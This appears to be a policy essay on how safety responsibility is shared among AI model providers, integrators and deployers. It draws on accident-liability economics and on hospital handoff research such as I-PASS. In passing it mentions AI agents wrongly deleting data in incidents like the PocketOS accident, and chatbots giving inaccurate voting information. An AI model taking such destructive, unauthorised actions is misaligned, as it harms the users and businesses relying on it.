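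A deployer can easily underestimate how much testing that takes, and an afternoon of trying out the agent will catch only the most common faults. Gringras calculates that a tester needs 500 questions with the scaffold and 500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe answers from 90% to about 84%. Rare failures are harder still to rule out. If an agent gets through 300 trial runs without deleting anything it shouldn't, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or ten wrongful deletions in every thousand tasks.

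Testing the finished agent also may not reveal why it fails. Neumann and Singh say that most audits examine either the model alone or the whole application as a black box, so they miss how the application's parts interact. Gringras could trace the missing answer options because he had written the scaffold and could log every call. A deployer would have seen only that the answers got worse, and would have needed the integrator's help to find out why.

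### Safeguards that may not come with the model

An integrator that buys access to a model may not get every safeguard in the provider's own product. A dispute in autumn 2026 over chatbots and voting raised this possibility. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask before the US midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or out of date.

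Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) had described its election safeguards, which include directing people to accurate voting information. NPR asked Anthropic about the difference for its November 2026 story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version.

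If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards probably don't explain most of Claude's errors, and the safeguards in the web version weren't working well enough either. But Anthropic's reply should worry integrators whoever is right, because other companies build Claude into their products through the developer interface. A company that tried Claude on the web, liked its answers about voting and then built a voter-information agent through the developer interface could have ended up without some of the web version's safeguards.

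The test covered answers rather than actions, and a wrong polling date is easier to check than most of what an agent does. Even so, Gardner reports that the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Testing only in English would have missed this difference, so a deployer with Spanish-speaking customers would have to test the agent in Spanish, whatever its supplier had found in English.

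## Would each company invest enough in safety on its own?

A deployer that tests its agent in Spanish pays for the tests itself, but much of the benefit goes to others. Its customers avoid bad answers, and the integrator and model provider avoid some damage to their reputations. Economists who study accidents have worked out when a company in this position will still spend as much on safety as it should.

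Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost the victim 100. If the injurer takes no care, the probability of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, because high care costs 3 more and reduces the expected loss by only 2. But an injurer that never has to pay for accidents will take no care. If it has to compensate victims in full, it will choose moderate care, because it then bears both the cost of care and the accident losses.

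The same reasoning applies to everyone who can reduce a risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that victims who always receive full compensation have no incentive to be careful either. Similarly, if a deployer pays for every mistaken cancellation and the model provider pays nothing, the provider has less reason to prevent these mistakes. However, Shavell assumes that the parties have no contract with each other. Neighbouring companies in an AI supply chain usually do, and a contract can make a company pay for risks that the law lets it ignore.

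A court could also set a standard of care for each party and hold it liable only if it fell short. In Shavell's analysis, this gives both parties good incentives if the court knows how much care is best and can observe how much each took. A court could easily check whether an integrator had added a confirmation screen, but would find it much harder to tell how thoroughly a provider had looked for rare failures during training. The provider could therefore look less thoroughly without being found to fall short.

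### The least-cost avoider

If one company has to bear the whole loss, an appealing choice is the one that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Economists call that company the least-cost avoider, a concept they associate with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In the PocketOS accident, the least-cost avoider was arguably Railway, which would only have had to extend an existing delay to its API.

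As Shavell points out, the idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident by itself. But many precautions for AI agents only work together. Suppose a provider's updates are expected to cause a deployer's customers losses of 10 a year. The provider could announce each update in advance, at a cost of 2, and the deployer could then test its agent on the new version, at a cost of 3. Together these precautions prevent the whole loss, but neither prevents any of it alone.

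The provider's precaution is cheaper, but if the provider bore the whole loss, the deployer would have no reason to test, so the provider would gain nothing by announcing its updates. If the deployer bore the whole loss, the provider would have no reason to announce its updates, so the deployer would gain nothing by testing. If they split the loss equally, each would have reason to spend 2 or 3 to save 5, but only if it expected the other to take its precaution too. A company that bears the whole loss could also pay the other to take its precaution, as long as it can check that the other does so.

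The rule can fail even when either company could prevent the accident alone. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) considers parties that can't observe each other's costs and so can't predict which of them a court will hold liable. Care by either party makes liability less likely for both, so each pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit, and both take too little care. The paper shows that regulation removes this problem.

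"Cheapest" also covers several questions that can have different answers. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) separates six factors, including who can reduce the risk most cheaply and who can best bear it. PocketOS could have removed the token from its files in minutes, but Anthropic could have absorbed the loss far more easily. For accidents in which nobody was careless, the paper finds that splitting the loss can be better than placing it all on one party when these factors conflict.

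### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring a minimum level of safety, but a rule for one company also affects what the others do. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this as a game between the provider of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist roughly corresponds to the integrator of an AI agent.

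The provider moves first and raises the product's safety from 0 to $b_0$. The specialist then raises it to $b_1$. A safer product brings in more revenue, which the companies share. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. In a simple case, revenue equals $b_1$ and the companies split it equally, so their payoffs are:

$$\text{Provider: } \frac{b_1}{2} - b_0^2 \qquad \text{Specialist: } \frac{b_1}{2} - (b_1 - b_0)^2$$

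The specialist moves last, so we consider its decision first. Each extra unit of safety brings it half a unit of revenue at a marginal cost of $2(b_1 - b_0)$. These are equal when it has added 0.25, so it adds that amount to whatever safety level it receives from the provider. The provider can predict this, and the same calculation leads it to add 0.25 too. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

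Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.45. Under this rule, the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45, because the provider can now stop investing. The specialist will raise safety from 0 to 0.45 by itself, since doing so still earns it a small profit of 0.0225. The provider's payoff rises to 0.225.

Without the rule, the provider would have lost money by doing this, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and revenue would have halved. The rule prevents that loss by forcing the specialist to make up most of the difference.

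| Minimum safety required | Provider's contribution | Safety of finished product | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 from the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 from the provider, 0.45 from the specialist | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 from the provider, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

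In this example, a minimum for the specialist alone backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by investing as before. Above 0.5, the product has to be safer than it was without regulation, but the specialist may be worse off. With a minimum of 0.6, the provider contributes only about 0.05, just enough to stop the specialist from giving up, and the specialist makes no profit.

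Also requiring 0.3 from the provider solves the problem. The specialist adds its usual 0.25, so the product reaches 0.55. This is already above the specialist's own minimum of 0.45, so that minimum has no effect here.

With the stricter pair of minimums in the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They can't achieve this by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last. If the provider raised safety to 0.5 first, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by raising it to 0.75 but only 0.25 by raising it to 1. Stopping at 0.75 would leave the provider with 0.125, so the provider wouldn't trust the specialist's promise. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this may explain why some companies call for it. A contract could serve the same purpose if the companies could measure safety well enough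 to enforce it, though a regulator would have to measure safety too.

The equal split is a simplification, since Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over their shares before either invests. In their example, the specialist's minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The provider then gets almost 88% of the revenue and still contributes 0.245, and the product's safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. So whether the provider withdraws completely depends on the fixed split, and the harm can be much smaller when the companies bargain.

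Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, under any fixed split that gives both companies something, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire and lower safety. The range of such minimums is narrower when the provider's share is small. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 simulated games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Minimums backfired in these games too, when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mostly on the specialist.

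### A model in which minimum standards don't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first pays for general safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers. Only the agencies lose money when an accident happens, through fines or damage to their reputations.

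Each agency has a target, the point beyond which more safety training would cost more than it saved. Suppose the target is 100 training examples suited to the agency's business, and the provider's general training is worth 40 of them. The agency collects the other 60. If the provider had done nothing, the agency would have collected all 100. The total is 100 either way, so a legal minimum of 80 in total changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 makes the agency do more.

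Tsoy proves that minimum standards for either the agencies or the provider never reduce total investment in safety. Strict standards reduce profits, and if they are too strict, agencies may decide not to use AI or the provider may leave the market.

But the provider may still invest too little. In an invented example that follows Tsoy's formulas, there are ten agencies, and a training example costs the provider 1 and an agency 16. The provider's examples are less relevant to the agencies' work, so it needs 1,600 of them to match 40 of an agency's and 6,400 to match 80. Going from 1,600 to 6,400 would cost the provider 4,800 and save the ten agencies 6,400 in total. But if the provider has half the bargaining power, it can recover only half of that saving, 3,200, through its fees. It would lose money on the extra examples, so it stops at 1,600.

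The chatbots are equally safe either way, because every agency still reaches its target of 100. The provider's underinvestment mostly wastes money here, since ten agencies each do work that the provider could have done once for all of them. But it can make chatbots less safe when the agencies don't add their own training to make up for it.

Competition, by contrast, generally leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

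Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, without adding to the total, nobody's investment or profit changes, because the provider raises its fee by the same amount. For example, an agency that pays a fee of 5 and expects accidents to cost it 10 pays 15 in total. If the provider takes on 4 of the accident costs, it raises the fee to 9, and the agency still pays 15.

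This seems to contradict the principle that a company without liability will underinvest. It happens because, in this version, the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's safety work as well as the fee, so their contract takes account of both companies' risks. The result is much less plausible for a small deployer that accepts a provider's standard terms.

### Why the two models disagree

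Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. How the provider gets paid seems to matter most.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the provider invests. A rule that fixes the product's safety at 0.45 also fixes the revenue, so any work by the provider would only save the specialist money, and the provider would get none of that saving. In Tsoy's model, the companies agree on the fee after the provider has invested, so the provider can charge for some of the savings from its investment.

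Changing only how the provider is paid in Laufer and colleagues' example would remove the backfiring, though neither paper tries this. Suppose the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the provider a flat fee, which they agree on after the provider has invested. The fee is half of what the specialist will have left after its own safety costs. The specialist now adds 0.5, because it keeps all the extra revenue. The provider still adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.75. A minimum below 0.75 no longer gives the provider a reason to cut back, because by doing less the provider would lose half of whatever that work would have saved the specialist.

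The specialist's response to the provider's effort also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' unregulated game, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product. Tsoy's agencies instead add whatever is needed to reach a fixed target. Competition affects how high that target is, but the agencies would make up the difference even without competition.

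Different economic models probably fit different parts of the industry. A large integrator such as Salesforce can presumably negotiate with a model provider over price and safety, as in Tsoy's model, but a company the size of PocketOS probably can't. A provider that sells to thousands of small customers at a list price can't charge each of them for the safety work it has saved them, although a reputation for safe models might bring it more customers. The warning about backfiring is therefore more relevant to rules that place the whole burden on small deployers.

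### What the models leave out

Both models treat safety as a total that each company adds to, so a downstream company that spends enough can always make up for a provider that does too little. This assumption fails for advance notice and retesting, because neither works without the other, and for changes by the provider that no downstream company can reverse. In such cases, a provider that cut back on safety could do more damage than either model predicts.

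Both models also assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce a minimum. Tsoy acknowledges this and assumes perfect enforcement, with large enough fines. In practice, a regulator would struggle to tell a product at 0.45 from one at 0.5, the difference in the backfiring example. Gringras found that even the scaffold can change a model's score. A company could also spend its money on what the official test measures and neglect other aspects of safety.

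Rare catastrophes are an even harder case. Tsoy excludes them and considers only less serious errors that become predictably less frequent as companies add training data. A catastrophe may also cause more harm than the responsible company can pay for, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with assets of 50 million has a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 1 billion. The expected harm is 1 million, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is 50,000. It would refuse to spend 100,000 on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even if it were fully liable.

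The models also largely leave out harm to outsiders. In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety benefits companies by bringing in revenue. But a business that buys an agent may not pay extra to protect people who aren't its customers. A company may do too little even when its own customers would benefit. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) notes that collecting new data and retraining a model can be good for society but cost the company more than it gains.

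Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, but an appendix adds it. Including this harm doesn't always raise the best level of safety spending. Accidents are expensive, so safety training lowers the agencies' costs and leads them to serve more customers. If training can't prevent many of the remaining accidents, the extra use can do more harm than the training avoids.

Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues offer proofs and simulated games, and Tsoy's results are mathematical. The papers show that a weak rule for deployers could lead providers to cut back on safety under some payment arrangements, but not that any provider has done so. A researcher could check by comparing providers' safety spending before and after a rule that applied only to their customers, but providers have little reason to publish those figures.

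## What have hospitals learned about errors when patients change hands?

Hospitals have studied for decades what goes wrong when one person takes over responsibility from another. When a doctor's shift ends, she passes her patients to a colleague, usually in a short conversation with a written summary. This is called a handoff, and it transfers responsibility for the patients as well as information about them.

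At the University of Chicago's hospital in 2004, for example, interns (first-year doctors) typed up a document about their patients and talked a covering intern through it before going home. The covering intern looked after those patients overnight as well as her own, and noted any events in the margins. In the morning, the first intern collected the document and heard what had happened. Doctors on night shifts usually have more patients than they would by day, don't know most of them, and have fewer senior doctors to ask.

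### What gets lost

For *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005) interviewed 26 of these interns, who were caring for 82 patients, and asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because of a poor handoff. The interns described 25 incidents. Often nobody had told them about an active medical problem, a medicine or a test. In 21 incidents, the poor handoff left the intern unsure what to do.

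One covering intern took more than six calls about a patient whose blood pressure often went above 200. The problem was two days old, but nobody had told the covering intern about it. Later that day, the patient's usual intern complained that the covering intern hadn't told her the patient needed intravenous medication. Information was lost at both handoffs, even though the covering intern had just spent a night dealing with the effects of the first omission.

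The interns also described 21 of the worst events of the past year. In five of them, staff tried to resuscitate a patient who had a "Do Not Resuscitate" order, because the written summary left the order out. We can't estimate how often handoffs fail from these interviews, since Arora and colleagues asked only about failures, and at one hospital. But most of the missing information was ordinary and would have taken seconds to write down.

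Doctors often don't notice that a handoff has failed. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues asked interns on a children's ward to predict what the colleagues taking over would report as the most important information about each patient, then asked those colleagues. In 60% of cases, the departing intern had not conveyed the most important item but believed they had. Both sides rated the handoffs highly. The handoffs took place in unusually good conditions, with a designated room and more experienced doctors supervising, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

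The 60% figure probably overstates how much information was lost, because an item counted as a failure if the receiving intern heard it but didn't also name it as important. An instruction such as "check her potassium at ten" is apparently easier to take in than a fact such as "her potassium has been a bit low". Interns successfully communicated 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts.

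A simulation in Geneva gave similar results. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024), 30 doctors took over invented patients and then handed them to a colleague. On average, the doctors passed on 52% of what a panel of experts considered essential, and more than 60% of what they said wasn't on the experts' list. Senior doctors did no better than juniors. Experts can disagree about what is essential, so these percentages are rough.

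Some important information doesn't exist yet when the patient changes hands. A hospital doctor may order a blood test whose result arrives after the patient has gone home, and the family doctor may not know to expect it. Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, followed 2,644 patients leaving two hospitals. For 41% of them, at least one result came back after they left. A reviewing doctor judged that 191 of the 2,033 late results might require action. The researchers asked the patients' doctors about 155 of these and got answers about 105. The doctors had been unaware of 65, and agreed that 24 of those 65 required action, eight urgently. The researchers couldn't establish whether any patient came to harm.

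Hospital discharge summaries often omit test results that are still pending when the patient moves to the next doctor. American Medical News (2009) reported on a study in which only a quarter of summaries mentioned any pending result and 13% listed them all. The federal health research agency AHRQ adds that only 67% identified who would provide the follow-up care. The other third would not have shown who was responsible for checking the results, even if they had listed every pending test.

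Staff can lose track of who is responsible for a patient even when they pass on the right information. In *Exploring a weak link in hospital care handoffs and signouts* (Today's Hospitalist), Arora worries that covering doctors think they are "babysitting" until the patient's own doctor returns, and so won't make an extra effort. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, read 74 safety reports from orthopaedic surgery departments. Communication between staff had broken down in 40% of them. Confusion about who was responsible for the patient was more common (22%) than inadequate information in the handoff (17%).

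### Does a change of doctor harm patients?

A poor handoff does not always cause harm, because the new doctor can read the chart, ask a nurse or examine the patient. So researchers have also tried to measure harm directly.

Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994), in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, studied 3,146 patients at an urban teaching hospital over four months. Doctors confidentially reported complications of treatment that had prolonged a patient's stay or left a disability. A panel of specialists confirmed 124 of these events and judged 54 potentially preventable. The researchers matched each patient who had a potentially preventable event with two similar patients. A doctor from another team had been covering in 26% of the preventable cases and 12% of the matched cases. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including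 how ill the patients were, the odds of a preventable event were about six times as high under a covering doctor.

The 26% is only 14 of 54 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the sixfold increase runs from 1.4 to 26.7, so the true effect could be fairly modest.

Two later studies found no relationship between changes of doctor and adverse events. *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (Fletcher, Singh and Schapira, 2016) examined changes of junior doctor at three sites, and *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events* (O'Leary, Turner and Christensen, 2015) examined transfers between hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients. Hospitals may have got better at handoffs in the intervening twenty years. The situations also differ, since a hospitalist who takes over a patient's care has more reason to get to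 know the patient than an outsider filling in for a night. A change of doctor is probably dangerous mainly when the new doctor knows little about the patient and has nobody to ask.

### Where the 70% and 80% figures come from

Papers about handoffs often begin with an alarming statistic. In *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona (2023) write that communication failure accounts for up to 70% of the causes of adverse events. They cite the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and summarized the "sentinel events" reported to it, the most serious accidents, such as unexpected deaths. Other researchers using the Joint Commission's data put the share at over 60%, or two in three.

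The 70% claim is based on a real figure, but that figure covers the worst reported accidents, not medical errors in general. These accidents usually have several causes, and communication is only one of them. Communication also includes much more than handoffs. For example, a surgeon's failure to explain a risk to the patient is a communication failure that a structured handoff between doctors would not have prevented.

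The 80% figure is harder to trace to any data, and Huber and colleagues use it for two different claims. They write in their summary that miscommunication accounts for up to 80% of preventable medical errors, but in their introduction that ineffective handoffs are responsible for 80% of serious medical errors. The second statement is far stronger, and studies of malpractice claims suggest a much lower number.

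Humphrey and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, reviewed a random sample of American malpractice claims from 2001 to 2011. They found a communication failure in 49% of the claims, and 40% of those failures involved a handoff, so about one claim in five involved a failed handoff. They judged that a handoff tool might have averted 77% of the failed handoffs, or about 15% of all claims.

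The 15% is a judgement by people who knew how each case had ended. *Improving patient handoffs helps reduce malpractice claims* notes that Christopher Landrigan, one of the researchers, co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, which promotes such a tool. Other analyses found fewer communication failures. *Communication failures linked to 1744 deaths in five years* (Bailey, 2016) reports that an insurer's research arm found them in 30% of cases. *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication* (Tremont) reports that the same group found them in 40% a decade later. Communication failures are probably more common in malpractice claims than among errors in general, because patients who feel ignored are more likely to sue.

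### How I-PASS works

The usual remedy is to give every handoff the same structure. One of the older ones, SBAR, came from the Navy and stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Nurses phoning a doctor can use it to explain what is happening, give the relevant history, suggest what is wrong and ask for what they want done.

Researchers designed I-PASS specifically for handoffs. It adds a plan for what might go wrong and a check that the receiver has understood. Suppose a seven-year-old girl is in hospital with pneumonia, and the day doctor is about to go home:

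- Illness severity: The day doctor starts by calling the girl a "watcher", meaning that she might get worse. The other categories are "stable" and "unstable". The night doctor now knows to listen carefully to what follows.
- Patient summary: The girl came in yesterday with a fever and low oxygen. She is on antibiotics, needs a little extra oxygen and has eaten some dinner.
- Action list: The night doctor should look up a blood test at ten and examine the girl's breathing at midnight. Each task has a time and a person responsible for it.
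- Situation awareness and contingency planning: The girl could develop fluid around her lung. If she needs much more oxygen, the night doctor should order a chest X-ray and call the senior doctor.
- Synthesis by the receiver: The night doctor repeats the main points in her own words and asks questions. If she says she will check the blood test in the morning, the day doctor can correct her before leaving.

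Only the last element shows the day doctor what her colleague has understood. Doctors who haven't learned to do it rarely do. In the Geneva simulation, all 30 doctors asked questions about the patients they received, but only one summarised what he or she had heard, and only for one patient.

The mnemonic is part of a larger programme, the I-PASS bundle. Doctors attend a two-hour workshop, practise handoffs in role-play for an hour and complete a computer course. A written template has the same headings as the spoken handoff. Senior doctors learn to teach the method, watch handoffs and give feedback. A publicity campaign with a logo and posters is meant to keep people using the method after the training ends.

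### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They introduced the bundle for residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count.

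To count errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed all the ward's records and orders five days a week, along with incident reports and reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected error without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change. They agreed 70% of the time on the basic type of incident and settled the rest by discussion, so these counts involve a fair amount of judgement.

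| Events per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 | −21% |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | −36% |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

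Handoffs didn't take significantly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. (Later papers sometimes misreport the study. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, give the fall in errors as 26%, and Soares and colleagues put the number of centres at eleven.)

All nine hospitals adopted I-PASS, so there was no comparison group. If the hospitals also got better software or ran other safety campaigns during those months, those changes could explain some of the improvement. The nurses collecting the data knew which period they were in, and might have looked less hard for errors once the programme was running. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish for certain that I-PASS caused the improvement.

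They still think I-PASS is the most likely explanation, and they have some good reasons. Handoffs improved on all 14 elements they measured, so there was a plausible way for errors to fall. Harm that wasn't due to an error hardly changed, as we would expect if I-PASS was responsible. If the nurses had been less thorough, they would probably have found less harm of every kind.

The results varied a lot between hospitals, though. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. Much of the improvement came from two hospitals that started with over twice the error rate of any other. Their rates fell from 54.0 to 29.8 and from 56.3 to 39.8 errors per 100 admissions, but unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves. At the other seven hospitals combined, errors fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions. At one of those seven, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0, although this could be chance.

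Handoffs improved even at the three hospitals where errors didn't fall significantly. Starmer and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they suggest that the hospitals may have differed in how they detected errors or applied the programme, or that the study was too small to detect a drop in errors at every site. A hospital therefore can't assume that errors have fallen just because its handoffs have improved.

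It is also unclear why I-PASS reduced some errors and not others. Medication errors made up almost half of the total at the start and barely changed. About 40% of the overall fall was in errors classified as "other and multifactorial". Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero. A drop that complete may partly reflect a change in how the reviewers classified errors.

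### What happened at other hospitals

Most later researchers have measured whether doctors follow the structure, which takes much less work than counting errors. In the short term, doctors usually do follow it. At a Brazilian children's hospital, Soares and colleagues found that training raised the share of handoffs with an action list from 31% to 81%, and with a contingency plan from 16% to 73%. The share of time spent on interruptions and unrelated talk fell from 18% to 2.7%. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Khartoum stated the severity of the illness in 86% of handoffs after training, up from 40%. Neither team measured errors or harm.

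Stenquist and colleagues adapted the I-PASS handoff method for orthopaedic surgery at two trauma centres and examined 705 written handoffs. Eighteen months later, eight of the nine elements they checked were still better than before. But they found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients admitted before the change and 972 admitted after it.

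This is weak evidence against I-PASS. Most readmissions and infections are unrelated to handoffs, so even a large reduction in handoff errors might hardly affect them. The study also had far fewer patients than the nine-hospital study. But it does show that good adherence to a template, even for a year and a half, doesn't prove that patients are safer. Doctors also labelled only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which Stenquist and colleagues think is too few, and used the contingency section less over time.

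Sustaining a handoff routine can be harder than starting one. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's hospital in West Virginia where training had brought every element of I-PASS into at least 97% of handoffs. Eighteen months later, just as the hospital introduced software that arranged each patient's information under the I-PASS headings, the receiver repeated back the information in only 25% of handoffs, and the action list appeared in 42%. A one-hour lecture raised these figures to 37% and 91%.

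Doctors mentioned illness severity in 13% of handoffs both before and after the lecture. The figure is low partly because the observer counted only the words "stable", "watcher" and "unstable", and ignored phrases like "doing well". Yet all the residents surveyed said the software had improved handoffs. As in Chang and colleagues' study, doctors' satisfaction was a poor guide to what they had communicated. Tufts and colleagues suspect that residents relied on the screen to cover the important points and stopped saying them aloud.

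Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) report in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* that hospitalists at a large public hospital in Atlanta used a written I-PASS template 45% of the time during a trial and stopped using it when the trial ended. The hospital had introduced the template without the full I-PASS bundle. Doctors had to fill it in for every patient, however stable, and suspected that the night staff weren't reading it. Many preferred to send a chat message about the few patients who worried them, because they could see that a colleague had received it.

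The complaint is reasonable, because a doctor covering a hundred patients at night needs to know which five are likely to get worse, and a hundred complete summaries might make those five harder to find. The emergency doctors whom Heilman and colleagues consulted mostly liked I-PASS, but wanted shorter summaries and a single repeat-back after all the patients had been discussed. One thought the structure mattered less than the constant interruptions.

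Tufts and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Parent and colleagues (2018), which introduced a standard handoff course to groups of intensive care staff in a random order. Its main finding was that clinicians were better prepared, which is encouraging but doesn't show that errors fell. Soares and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Keebler and colleagues that found benefits for patients and staff, but publication bias and poor methods weakened its conclusions. They also cite a 2021 review of reviews by Desmedt and colleagues, which found no single best tool. However, Tremont reports that AHRQ named I-PASS the "leading structured handoff tool" in 2025. Tremont's article appeared in the magazine of an insurers' association that has a partnership with the I-PASS Institute.

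### Which parts seem to work

Repeating back has the clearest rationale, because it catches misunderstandings that neither doctor would otherwise notice. Arora and colleagues also cite some direct evidence from a simpler task, in which staff made fewer mistakes with test results given over the phone when they read them back. Yet doctors seem more willing to drop this element than any other. In Brazil it was rare before the training and no more common afterwards, and Soares and colleagues think the doctors saw it as a waste of time.

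Naming the person responsible for each unfinished task also makes sense. Arora and colleagues describe an emergency department that stopped phoning doctors with urgent laboratory results and put them on a computer system instead. Staff never checked 45% of the results. Everyone who needed the results could see them, but a phone call had also ensured that a particular person knew about them. None of the handoff studies tested naming a responsible person separately from the other changes, so its effect on errors is unknown.

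Regular checking probably explains why some hospitals kept up the new habits. Stenquist and colleagues sent reminders, monitored written handoffs, emailed doctors who weren't using the template and trained each new group of staff, and adherence lasted for 18 months. The West Virginia residents, whose adherence collapsed over a similar period, blamed infrequent retraining and poor teaching of new colleagues. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hospitals had different specialties, and Stenquist and colleagues assessed written handoffs while Tufts and colleagues observed spoken ones.

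The nine-hospital study can't separate the effects of these parts either, because every hospital introduced them all at once. So a hospital that copies only the mnemonic, as the one in Atlanta more or less did, can't expect the same 23% reduction in errors. It's also unclear whether the reduction would be as large for adults or would last for years. Stenquist and colleagues would have liked to count errors the way Starmer and colleagues did, but couldn't because of the cost and logistics.

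## Could AI companies use a structured handoff, and where does the comparison with hospitals fail?

AI companies already give each other plenty of written information, as hospital interns did before they had structured handoffs. Model providers publish developer guides and model cards or system cards, which report a model's abilities and test results. Integrators publish setup and security guides. The question is whether these documents serve the same purpose as a handoff.

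### What the companies pass on now

The most standardised document is the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers that sign the code commit to completing the form, which marks who should receive each item. An integrator gets the model's name and release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, and a description (with a recommended limit of 300 words) of the systems the model can or can't go into. The form has no field for known failure modes, safety test results, monitoring or ways to stop the model. Providers describe how they look for biases in their training data, but only regulators receive that description.

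If an integrator asks for more information, signatories promise to provide whatever it needs for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secrets. This helps if the integrator knows what to ask, but it may not, just as a covering intern doesn't ask about a patient's blood pressure if no one has mentioned it. The code also has a chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

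A provider may disclose a failure mode but put the advice about it somewhere else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed the model's use of stray tokens, adds that better instructions fix part of the problem in coding and that the company has changed Claude Code to reduce it. The passage doesn't describe those changes, which Cursor would most have wanted to know about.

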